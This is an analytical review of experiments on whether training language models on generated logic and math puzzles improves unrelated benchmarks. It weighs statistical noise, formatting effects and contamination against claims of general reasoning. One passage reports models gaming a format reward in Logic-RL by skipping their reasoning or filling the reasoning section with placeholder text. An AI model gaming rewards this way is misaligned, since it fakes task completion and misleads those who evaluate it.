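# Does Training on Synthetic Reasoning Tasks Improve Unrelated Benchmarks? Evidence on Transfer in Language Models

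## Generated tasks, fine-tuning and the measurement of transfer

A large language model, a program that continues text, acquires most of its abilities from a vast body of human writing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material. Since early 2025, a growing share of that narrower material has come from other programs. In a *procedurally generated task*, a program produces both the problems and the correct answers, in any number and at an adjustable difficulty. For example, a short script can write logic puzzles, equations or graph problems and mark the answers without human involvement.

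Training a language model on puzzles is useful mainly if it also improves the model's performance on other tasks. Several research groups have reported that models trained on generated tasks often score higher on established tests of mathematics, logic and algorithms whose problems were not in the training data. *Transfer* means a change in performance on tasks outside the training data, and a fall is called *negative transfer*. Researchers measure the change against the *base model*, which here means the model before the fine-tuning under study, regardless of any earlier training.

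A model might improve on a benchmark that seems unrelated to its training because it has learned to reason better in general, because the benchmark resembles the training tasks, or because its answers are formatted more cleanly. If narrow training builds general skill, a model trained only on puzzles should also improve at tasks that nobody chose or tested. If the gain comes from resemblance or formatting, the list of training tasks is a fair guide to what the model will be able to do, and a higher benchmark score is weak evidence about anything else.

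### A puzzle and its checker

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. The solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. In one of their examples, Zoey says "Oliver is not a knight", and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

If Zoey is a knight, her remark is true and Oliver is a knave. Oliver's statement says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave, which is true when both claims are true or both are false. In this case both are false, so his statement is true. A knave cannot make a true statement, so Zoey must be a knave. Her remark is then false, which makes Oliver a knight. Both claims in his statement are now true, so the statement is true, as a knight's must be. The only solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

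A program can reach the same result by trying every assignment, of which there are four for two people and 256 for eight. The generator fills logical templates with names and statements. Two settings control the difficulty: the number of people (two to eight) and the number of logical operators combined in the statements (one to four). Each puzzle has exactly one solution. The checker compares only the model's final answer with that solution, not the reasoning before it, so a random guess on a two-person puzzle passes one time in four.

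*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of more than 100 such generators, each with its own checker. Some settings change a task's difficulty (the number of nodes in a graph, the degree of a polynomial), others change its structure (the depth of a proof), and others change only its wording or variable names. The library sorts its tasks into groups such as algebra, graphs and games. A group of tasks that share a structure is a *task family*.

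Generated tasks are useful to experimenters because they can tell from the settings exactly how a test problem differs from the training problems, and a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to a fresh instance. But a fresh instance can still be of a familiar type. Before any puzzle training, Xie and colleagues' starting model solved 49% of two-person puzzles and 40% of three-person ones, compared with the 25% and 12.5% expected from guessing.

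### Imitation and reward

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate the answers or worked solutions paired with the problems in a training set. Given the problem and the solution so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that the solution actually contains, so the loss is close to zero if that probability was near one and large if it was low. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many batches. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, describe the procedure as minimising the cross-entropy loss over all training tokens.

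Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on school math word problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full written solutions, but only 5.2% when trained on final answers alone. The worked solutions are therefore part of the treatment in a transfer experiment that uses supervised fine-tuning. If a stronger model wrote them, the model being trained may pick up the stronger model's habits as well as learning to solve the puzzles.

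*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. Training runs in a loop:

1. The generator supplies a problem.
2. The model writes several answers to it. Each usually consists of a *chain of thought*, the reasoning written out before the final answer, and then the answer itself. The model samples its tokens at random from its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
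3. The checker gives each attempt a reward.
4. The training program makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
5. The updated model takes the next problem.

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open models. Earlier methods scored a model's answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences. Tulu 3 replaced that network with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, used the same principle at scale, with 32 questions in each training step and 16 attempts at each question.

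How strongly should each attempt count? Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It grades each attempt against the others on the same problem. If the rewards for one problem have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, an attempt $i$ that earns reward $r_i$ has the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}.$$

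If a model makes four attempts at the Zoey and Oliver puzzle and one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a muddled step in a correct attempt becomes more probable along with the good steps. To keep the model from moving too far, the objective also caps the change in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

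If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem's rewards provide no training signal, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out. Adjustable difficulty is useful partly because it lets an experimenter counter this by keeping problems in the range where the model sometimes succeeds.

Most set-ups add a *format reward*, a reward for giving the answer in the required form, whether or not it is correct. DeepSeek-R1 gave the accuracy and format rewards equal weight. Stojanovski and colleagues set correctness at 1.0 and format at 0.2, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify the smaller format reward. If all four attempts at a problem are wrong and two have the right form, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update is then at full strength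 but trains only the format, even though the model cannot solve the problem. The training curves in *REASONING GYM* jump at the start, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the jump to formatting.

Models can also earn the format reward without reasoning. Under early versions of the rules in *Logic-RL*, the model skipped the reasoning section, repeated the question inside it, or filled it with the words "thinking process here". Xie and colleagues tightened the rules step by step until such answers lost a point.

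### How far a test lies from the training data

"The model generalised" can describe very different achievements. Take a model that has trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven characters. In rough order of distance, a researcher could test it on:

- new instances, meaning unseen puzzles of the same sizes;
- harder instances, such as puzzles with eight characters;
- new tasks in the same family, for example a different kind of deduction puzzle;
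- another family, such as algebra or graph problems;
- an established benchmark, which other people wrote for other purposes.

Success on new instances shows little more than that the model has not merely memorized answers. Puzzles with eight characters are an *out-of-distribution test*, meaning that they differ from the training problems in a specified way, in this case size. A model can pass this test by carrying out the same procedure for longer. Claims about general reasoning therefore have to rest mainly on results from new tasks, other task families and benchmarks.

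Studies test transfer at different distances from the training tasks. Xie and colleagues tested eight-person puzzles and competition mathematics, with a wide gap between the two. Stojanovski and colleagues tested a held-out task from the training family, then tasks from other families, then two mathematics benchmarks.

The order is only rough, because a well-known benchmark can still be similar to the training tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues, for example, trained on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and then tested on school and competition mathematics, so training and test shared much of their subject matter.

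### The benchmarks

Five tests recur in this literature.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers compose all 8,500 of them.
- MATH covers harder ground, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions in seven subjects, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Many studies use MATH-500, a subset of 500.
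- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, tests strong school students. Its organiser, the MAA (Mathematical Association of America), sets 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Researchers usually join the year's two papers into one test of 30 problems, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, does for 2025.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tests general reasoning through 23 tasks, some linguistic, such as understanding dates, and some algorithmic, such as evaluating Boolean expressions. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) sets out how its creators chose them from a larger collection: among other criteria, they dropped every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater.
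- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) replaces each BBH task with a harder one that tests similar skills, over longer inputs and more steps. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, introduced it after leading models had passed 90% on BBH.

BBH has weaknesses that matter for measuring transfer. Kazemi and colleagues count eight tasks with only two possible answers and five more with at most five, so guessing earns a respectable score. They also found tasks that can be solved by shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, for example, a drawing command with three line segments always means a triangle. A model could therefore raise its score by putting every answer in a form the grader can read, or by learning the shortcuts. BBEH removes many of these weaknesses, but it is so hard that many smaller models score near chance on it, as *ReSyn* (2026) reports.

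The strongest models have little room left to improve on the mathematics tests. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports that frontier models score close to 100% on AIME problems, and *SAT* (2026), a paper on shortening model reasoning, lists about 95% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. The transfer experiments mostly use small models with lower starting scores, so their results alone don't show how the same training would affect the strongest systems.

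RLVR does not produce broad gains by default. Tulu 3 applied it to the GSM8K and MATH training problems and to instructions with checkable constraints. Its 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, but only 0.2 on BBH, and it lost 1.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

### Scores, samples and noise

The plainest score is the share of problems that the model gets right in one attempt, or pass@1. More generally, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. The researcher draws $n$ answers per problem, with $n$ at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and averages over all problems the quantity

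$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73.

Comparing pass@$k$ at small and large $k$ helps to distinguish more reliable use of an existing ability from a new ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts and the fine-tuned model solves it in 12 of 16. Pass@1 triples, while pass@16 is 1 in both cases, so training has made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model had failed all 16 times, a success after fine-tuning would look more like a new ability, though the base model might still solve the problem occasionally in a larger sample. Pass@$k$ can mislead when answers are easy to guess, because four random guesses on a yes-or-no question include the right answer 94% of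 the time.

Each of these scores is an estimate, and it is imprecise when the test is small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a larger pool. For a score $p$ on $n$ problems with one attempt each, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A model that solves 6 of the 30 AIME problems scores 20%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/30}$, or 7.3 percentage points.

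| Test | Problems | Value of one problem | Standard error at a score of 20% | Standard error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 7.3 points | 9.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH test set | 5,000 | 0.02 points | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's AIME score from 20% to 30%, which means it solves three more problems. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, larger than the gain. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes some of the noise because both tend to miss the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to about 8 points, so the ten-point gain is still unconvincing.

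Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow on small tests, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For 6 correct out of 30, the usual 95% interval runs from 6% to 34%, and the Wilson interval from 10% to 37%.

Random sampling of answers adds to the uncertainty. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points, and changing the computing hardware could shift a model's score by up to 8 points. They advise averaging at least ten runs. When they re-tested several small models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, the reported AIME gains were within the starting model's ordinary variation.

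Averaging over more runs makes scores less noisy. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points for the mean of 16 runs and 0.7 for the mean of 64. But those figures cover only the randomness of the model's sampling. The test has just thirty problems, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different thirty.

Repeatedly testing one trained model also doesn't measure the variation between training runs, which can be much larger than the variation between tests. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three runs of the same method with different seeds, which scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Resampling the answers of any one trained model typically changed scores on the larger benchmarks by 0.6 points. A transfer study that trains a model only once therefore can't estimate the variation between runs, however carefully it tests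 that model.

### Rival explanations of a gain

Even if a gain is real, meaning it is large enough and holds on a big enough test across several training runs, it has at least six possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same result.

The most ambitious explanation is that the model has learned a widely usable skill, such as keeping track of cases, checking a step before building on it, or backing out of a dead end. A more modest explanation is that the benchmark tasks resemble the training tasks. BBH includes tasks on evaluating Boolean expressions and closing brackets in the right order, which a generator could produce in minutes, and training on similar tasks is closer to practice than to transfer. Scores for each task help to distinguish the two explanations, because if resemblance is the cause, the gains should be concentrated in the tasks most like the training data.

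Fine-tuning on generated tasks can raise a model's benchmark score by teaching it the answer format, without improving its reasoning. An automatic grader counts a correct answer in the wrong place as an error, so a base model that often misplaces its answers can gain points by learning where to put them. One control is to train the model on the format alone and measure how much of the gain this reproduces.

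A puzzle-trained model might do better on mathematics simply because it writes longer answers, which leave more room for intermediate steps and corrections. In *Logic-RL*, the average answer grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens during training. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in R1-Zero's training, both answer length and performance jumped. Comparing models at equal answer length would show whether length explains the gain.

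*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark problems or their answers in a model's earlier training data. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, yet fail on tests that appeared after their training data ended. Contamination can distort a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version even though both have it, because fine-tuning can make a model more likely to produce what it has already memorised. Some models' mathematics scores have risen even when the rewards used in training were random and therefore unrelated to correctness. The natural safeguard is to use tests newer than the base model's training data.

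Finally, training may help a model use abilities it already had more reliably, raising pass@1 while leaving pass@k at large $k$ unchanged. Users who ask a question only once would then get correct answers more often, and this benefit could extend across many subjects. But the base model's existing abilities would limit the gains, so the same puzzles might help one model a lot and another only a little.

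## Reasoning Gym: training on one family of generated tasks and testing on others

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same kinds of generated mathematics problems. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, and the Llama model gained 1.1. Of their three transfer tests, this one was the furthest from the training tasks, since the other two used only tasks from their own library, Reasoning Gym. They concluded that the models had learned reasoning skills that carry over widely, but their results support a narrower claim.

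### How the library works

A user requests a task by name and specifies the number of problems and a random seed. The task "leg_counting" produces questions such as how many legs a crab, two lobsters, a human, a cow and a bee have in total (42). Each problem comes with its answer and a record of the values used to generate it. When a problem has many solutions, as a scrambled Rubik's cube does, the checker tests whether the proposed solution works instead of comparing it with a stored one.

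Stojanovski and colleagues wanted each task to have automatic checking, adjustable difficulty, and too many possible answers for a model to earn rewards by guessing. Some tasks don't meet the last criterion. For example, one asks whether a detector's light will be on, off or undetermined, so a blind guess is right a third of the time.

Problems in the hard presets are mostly longer versions of those in the easy presets, with more chances to make a mistake. The easy version of a matrix-rotation task uses grids with sides of 2 to 10, and the hard version uses 25 to 50. The Rubik's cube task goes from three layers and at most ten scrambling turns to five layers and at least 25 turns.

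Adjustable difficulty also made training more effective. In a separate experiment, the training program raised the difficulty whenever the model's recent success rate passed 70%. The resulting model scored 70.7% on spelling four-letter words backwards, compared with 30.0% for a model trained on all difficulty levels mixed together. On counting primes, the scores were 30.7% and 4.0%. These gains are on the tasks used for training, so they don't measure transfer.

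The library is now used well beyond its creators' small experiments. Stojanovski and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super among the projects that use it. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, by Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, translates the templates of 94 tasks to produce problems in 14 languages. Other researchers have found defects in some of the generators.

The library's families are labels its authors chose, and the boundaries are loose. The algorithmic family has 32 tasks, while code and induction have two each. The paper's appendix lists prime factorisation under algorithms in one place and under arithmetic in another. Any claim that a skill transferred from one family to another therefore depends partly on these labels.

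### A held-out task from the same family

For the within-family experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They trained it further with GRPO on several tasks from one family, then tested it on another task from that family, using 50 problems and three runs.

The noise in each score depends on whether the three runs reused the same 50 problems. If they did, the effective sample size is little more than 50, rather than the 150 it would be with fresh problems in each run. The table gives the standard error of each gain under both assumptions, treating the scores before and after training as independent.

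| Family | Before | After | Gain | Standard error, 150 answers | Standard error, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | +11.7 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Algorithmic | 52.3% | 59.7% | +7.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | +6.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | +2.0 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | +3.3 | – | – |

The algebra gain is clear under the generous assumption and borderline under the strict one. The arithmetic gain is just over two standard errors at best. The algorithmic and cognition gains are indistinguishable from noise under either assumption.

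The standard-error formula doesn't work for games because one score is zero. With 150 answers, a score of 3.3% means five successes, compared with none before training. If training had changed nothing, all five would come from the trained model about 3% of the time. This suggests that training helped, but the trained model still failed 29 times in 30, so it didn't learn much about the held-out game.

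The stated sample size of 150 answers (50 problems in three runs) might be too low, because a score of 52.3% would mean about 78.5 correct answers. Either the checker gave partial credit or the test had more answers than stated. Doubling the sample would shrink the standard errors by about 30%, which would make the arithmetic and games gains more certain but still leave the algorithmic gain below two standard errors.

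### Tests on other families

The model improved more when Stojanovski and colleagues trained it on one family of tasks and tested it on others. If transfer weakens as tasks become less similar, we would expect smaller gains, but the test tasks and starting scores also differed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Gain | Standard error, 150 answers | Standard error, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
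| Algorithmic | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | +29.1 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Algorithmic | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | +22.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% | +21.8 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% | +13.3 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Games | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.7% | +13.1 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% | +9.1 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The algebra and geometry gains exceed two standard errors even under the strict assumption. The cognition gains exceed that threshold only under the generous assumption, and the graph gain doesn't reach it under either. Some transfer was negative, with some scores falling on games and on the library's ARC tasks, in which a model must infer the rule that turns one grid of numbers into another.

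According to the appendix, the algorithmic run drew equally on ten tasks, including Caesar ciphers, matrix rotation, base conversion and measuring water with jugs. None of the ten involves a triangle, so resemblance between the training and test tasks is a poor explanation for the geometry gain. It might explain part of the algebra gain, because the ten tasks include cryptarithms (sums in which letters stand for unknown digits), which the paper lists under arithmetic.

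The results for games are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points but left the model close to zero on a game it had not seen. If the model had learned a general skill, such as planning ahead or tracking constraints, we would expect it to do better on a new game. The held-out game may have been too hard for a model of this size, but whatever improved the algebra scores may not be a skill at solving games.

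The choice of training family also made surprisingly little difference. Cognition rose by 13.3 points after logic training and by 13.1 after games training. Algebra rose by 29.1 points after logic training and by 21.8 after games training, a difference within the noise. These few results suggest that very different training tasks taught the model something in common, which could be a broad reasoning habit, such as working in explicit steps, or better answer formatting.

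### How much could formatting explain?

The training directly rewarded the form of answers through a format reward with a weight of 0.2. The settings for the algorithmic run also list a reward tied to answer length, with the same weight. Games are an extreme case because when every attempt at a problem fails, only these two rewards drive the GRPO update. A model can therefore train for hundreds of steps on puzzles it can't solve and still learn a lot about how to present an answer.

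A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model works out the right answer to a share $q$ of problems and puts a share $f$ of its right answers in a form that the checker accepts. Its score is

$$s = q \times f.$$

If the trained model always gets the form right, its algebra score of 52.9% is also its $q$. An untrained model with the same $q$ would score 23.8% if it got the form right 45% of the time. Formatting alone could therefore produce the whole algebra gain if the untrained model put more than half of its correct answers in the wrong form.

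For geometry, the untrained model would have to spoil about 97% of them, which seems high, but the task has unusually strict rules for the answer's format. In one example, the model must find the orthocentre, the point where the three altitudes meet, of a triangle with corners at (−1, −6), (4, 1) and (−7, 4). The exact answer is (7/23, −28/23), but the instructions require coordinates rounded to three decimal places and nothing else, so the expected reply is (0.304, −1.217). A model could get the geometry right and still answer in fractions or add a sentence of explanation. It could also make a mistake in the long division, which would be a calculation error.

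The same untrained model solved 48.5% of MATH, a set of competition problems that includes geometry. The required form or the decimal arithmetic therefore probably contributed to its near-zero score on the generated geometry problems.

Reasoning Gym does not report the controls that could separate the two explanations. Its appendices contain generator settings, sample problems, other models' scores and the training configuration, but not a model trained on the format reward alone, the share of answers in an acceptable form before and after training, or a comparison at equal answer length. Any one of these would have narrowed the possibilities with little extra compute, since the entire set of experiments took about 1,500 hours on a single graphics processor.

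### GSM8K and MATH

To test transfer to external benchmarks, Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. GSM8K scores rose by 0.5 points for both models, from 76.2% to 76.7% for Qwen. Qwen's MATH score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%.

The standard error of Qwen's GSM8K gain is about 1.7 points, more than three times the gain. For Llama, the standard error is at most 1.9 points. Neither result is distinguishable from no change, and a question-by-question comparison probably wouldn't alter that conclusion.

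Qwen's gain on MATH, however, is far too large to attribute to the choice of test questions. On the full set of 5,000 problems, the standard error is about 1 point, so the gain is nearly ten standard errors. Even on the 500-problem subset, it would be about three. Llama's 1.1-point gain is about one standard error on the full set. The 8.6-point difference between the two models' gains is also far too large to come from the choice of questions. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the appendix names only one trained Qwen model for this experiment.

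Subject matter may explain why the same model gained so much on MATH and almost nothing on GSM8K. The generated tasks include polynomial equations and triangle geometry, which are close to what MATH covers, whereas GSM8K consists of everyday word problems, on which Qwen already scored 76%.

The GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples, which showed the models the expected form of an answer. The MATH prompt contained none, so the models had to know the form already. The large gain therefore appeared on the test where learning the form would help most. By the calculation above, learning the form would account for the whole MATH gain if the untrained Qwen had lost one in six of its correct answers by formatting them wrongly. Llama also took MATH without examples, and its score barely changed, which might mean that its answers were already in the right form or that the training taught it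 little of any kind.

Neither explanation requires the model to have learned a skill that works outside mathematics. Mathematical training that raises a mathematics score is useful, but the transfer is between closely related tasks.

### Two broader benchmarks

A revised version of the paper adds a test that is less similar to the training tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues report that Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 8.7% to 16.3% after the mathematical training. The benchmark has more than 6,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain a gain of that size.

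But both scores are lower than guessing should produce. A model that guessed on BBH's eight two-answer tasks and on the five with at most five answers, and failed the other ten, would average at least

$$\frac{8 \times 50\% + 5 \times 20\%}{23} \approx 22\%.$$

The model most likely scored 8.7% because the grader could not find or recognise an answer in most of its responses, either because the answer was in the wrong place or because the model never reached one. After training, it scored 16.3%, which is still below the guessing level, so the increase is much better evidence that the model had begun to give gradable answers than that it reasoned better about dates or Boolean expressions.

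The revision also covers MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects with up to ten options per question. Mathematical training raised the mathematics score by 5.6 points and the physics score by 5.7, both close to three standard errors. The gains of 4.2 points in biology and 4.4 in computer science are less than two standard errors, because those sections have fewer questions and so larger standard errors.

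A second model, trained on algorithmic tasks, gained 4.3 points in psychology, which is also less than two standard errors. Reasoning skill would be a strange explanation for this gain, since tasks such as rotating matrices don't teach psychology. A model might well score higher in every subject if it read the options more carefully or more reliably ended its answer by naming a letter.

Evidence for widely transferable reasoning is strongest when the gain is large, the starting score is well above zero and the test is very different from the training tasks. None of the reported results meets all three conditions. Algebra after algorithmic training comes closest, with a gain of 29.1 points from a starting score of 23.8%, but the result comes from a single Qwen model and was graded by a checker from the same library as the training tasks. The MATH gain has a high enough starting score and plenty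 of test questions, but the test is similar to the training tasks and the gain did not appear in Llama. Qwen's mathematics scores can also rise when the training reward carries no information about correctness, so a gain in Qwen alone does not establish that the generated problems caused it.

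## Logic puzzles and mathematics benchmarks: the 2025 experiments

Reasoning Gym's clearest benchmark gain came from training on generated mathematics problems and testing on mathematics. In 2025 several groups reported a more surprising gain, in which training models on logic puzzles improved their performance on competition mathematics. A puzzle about liars has little visible in common with a problem in number theory, so these results became the evidence usually cited that training on puzzles improves general reasoning.

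Most of the experiments start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which come in a pretrained version that has only learned to continue text and an instruction-tuned version that has been trained further to answer requests. A pretrained model often answers questions clumsily, so it has more to gain from almost any kind of fine-tuning.

### Training on knights and knaves alone

Xie and colleagues used the narrowest training set, fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven characters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, for 3,600 steps. They used REINFORCE++, which gave better results than GRPO in their own comparison. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-character puzzles, which were not in the training data, it rose from 1% to 67%.

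The reward combines a score for format and a score for the answer. A response earns +1 if the reasoning and the answer each appear once, in the right order, between the required tags, and −1 if not. The answer earns +2 if it identifies every character correctly, −1.5 if it gets any of them wrong, and −2 if it is missing or unreadable.

| Response | Form | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right form, every character correct | +1 | +2 | +3 |
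| Right form, one character wrong | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Broken form, unreadable answer | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A model that gets six characters out of seven right receives no more reward than one that gets them all wrong. But moving from an unreadable answer to a readable wrong one adds 2.5 points, and moving from there to a correct answer adds another 3.5. Early in training, when the model solves few of the larger puzzles, much of the reward it can gain comes from making its answers readable.

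For mathematics, Xie and colleagues used AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and problems from the 2022 and 2023 AMC (American Mathematics Competitions), the easier contests through which students qualify for the AIME. They report improvements of 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC. Both figures are relative to the starting score, so a 125% improvement could mean going from 4% to 9% or from 20% to 45%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is closely related to the starting model, scored 6.3% on AIME 2024 in another group's tests. If the starting model scored about the same, a 125% improvement would be about 8 percentage points, or nine or ten more of the 120 problems set in those four years. The standard error of that difference would be about 4 points, so the gain is probably real but much smaller than "125%" suggests.

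Xie and colleagues argue that the model developed abstract ways of solving problems, citing habits such as checking earlier steps and exploring alternatives, which no training example demonstrated. Some of these habits were visible by step 10, when the model had seen only 80 puzzles, at eight per step. That seems too few to teach a new way of thinking. More likely, the starting model could already do these things and the training made it do them more often. Another puzzle-only experiment examines this possibility by drawing many samples per problem.

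Xie and colleagues compared two training runs to test whether longer answers improve accuracy. One model improved while its answers became slightly shorter, and the other wrote increasingly long answers without improving. The runs also differed in their settings and in puzzle difficulty, and the comparison measured accuracy on puzzles, not mathematics. The results show that length alone doesn't guarantee better answers, but longer answers may still have helped on the AIME.

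They also checked for memorisation by altering training puzzles slightly, for example by changing one character's statement. If a model solves a share $a$ of the training puzzles and still solves a share $c$ of those after the change, its memorisation score is $a(1-c)$. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles but only 60% of those after the change scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised this score quickly but improved test accuracy only slightly. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy much more, with little or no increase in memorisation. So the model did learn to solve knights-and-knaves puzzles, regardless of how much that learning transferred to mathematics.

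### Many logic tasks and no mathematics problems

*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) widened the training to 35 tasks, including Sudoku, ciphers, Minesweeper and bracket matching. Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to pretrained Qwen2.5 models, giving each response a reward of 1 if its format and answer were both correct, and 0 otherwise. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 33,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 16,000 easier problems from 27 of the tasks, because it never learned to solve the other eight. Other researchers have since used the SynLogic collection as supervised training data.

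The table compares their mathematics results with those of Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The AIME figures are averages over eight attempts per problem.

| Model and test | Pretrained | After logic training | Instruction-tuned by Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 64.6% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
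| 32B, AIME 2024 | 4.5% | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| 32B, AMC 2023 | 45.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 68.6% | 82.0% | 82.2% |

Every score rose, and the 32B model's 13.4-point gain on MATH-500 is about five standard errors. But the logic-trained models show no clear advantage over the instruction-tuned versions. The 7B model is one problem ahead on the 40-problem AMC test and 4.6 points behind on MATH-500. The 32B model is level on both tests and ahead only on the AIME, by about three problems out of 30, or roughly one standard error.

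Liu and colleagues take this near-equality as a sign that logical skill transfers to mathematics, since their models reached it without training on mathematics problems. It could also arise if the pretrained models already knew the mathematics and needed only some practice in answering questions, which both Alibaba's training and the puzzles would provide. A control trained only on the answer format would help to decide between these explanations.

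The phrase "without mathematics problems" also needs qualifying, because at least six of the tasks involve arithmetic: cryptarithms, a Sudoku variant with sums, two games of combining or completing equations, grids with prescribed row and column totals, and puzzles that define new mathematical operations. None closely resembles an AIME problem, but they require calculation as well as deduction.

The same models improved even more on BBH, from 45.2% to 66.5% for the 7B model and from 58.4% to 85.8% for the 32B model. But Liu and colleagues had taken some of their task types from BBH and BBEH, including Boolean expressions, bracket sequences and word sorting. Although they found no training problem identical to a test problem, much of the gain probably came from practice on the same types of task.

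### Adding puzzles to mathematics

A fairer test of what puzzles contribute is to train two models on mathematics and add puzzles for only one of them. Liu and colleagues did this with the pretrained 7B model. One run used 17,000 mathematics problems, and the other used those plus about 17,000 logic problems. After the same number of training steps, the two had similar average scores on the three mathematics tests, although the mixed run had worked through fewer mathematics problems. Puzzles could apparently replace some of the mathematics problems without hurting average performance on these tests.

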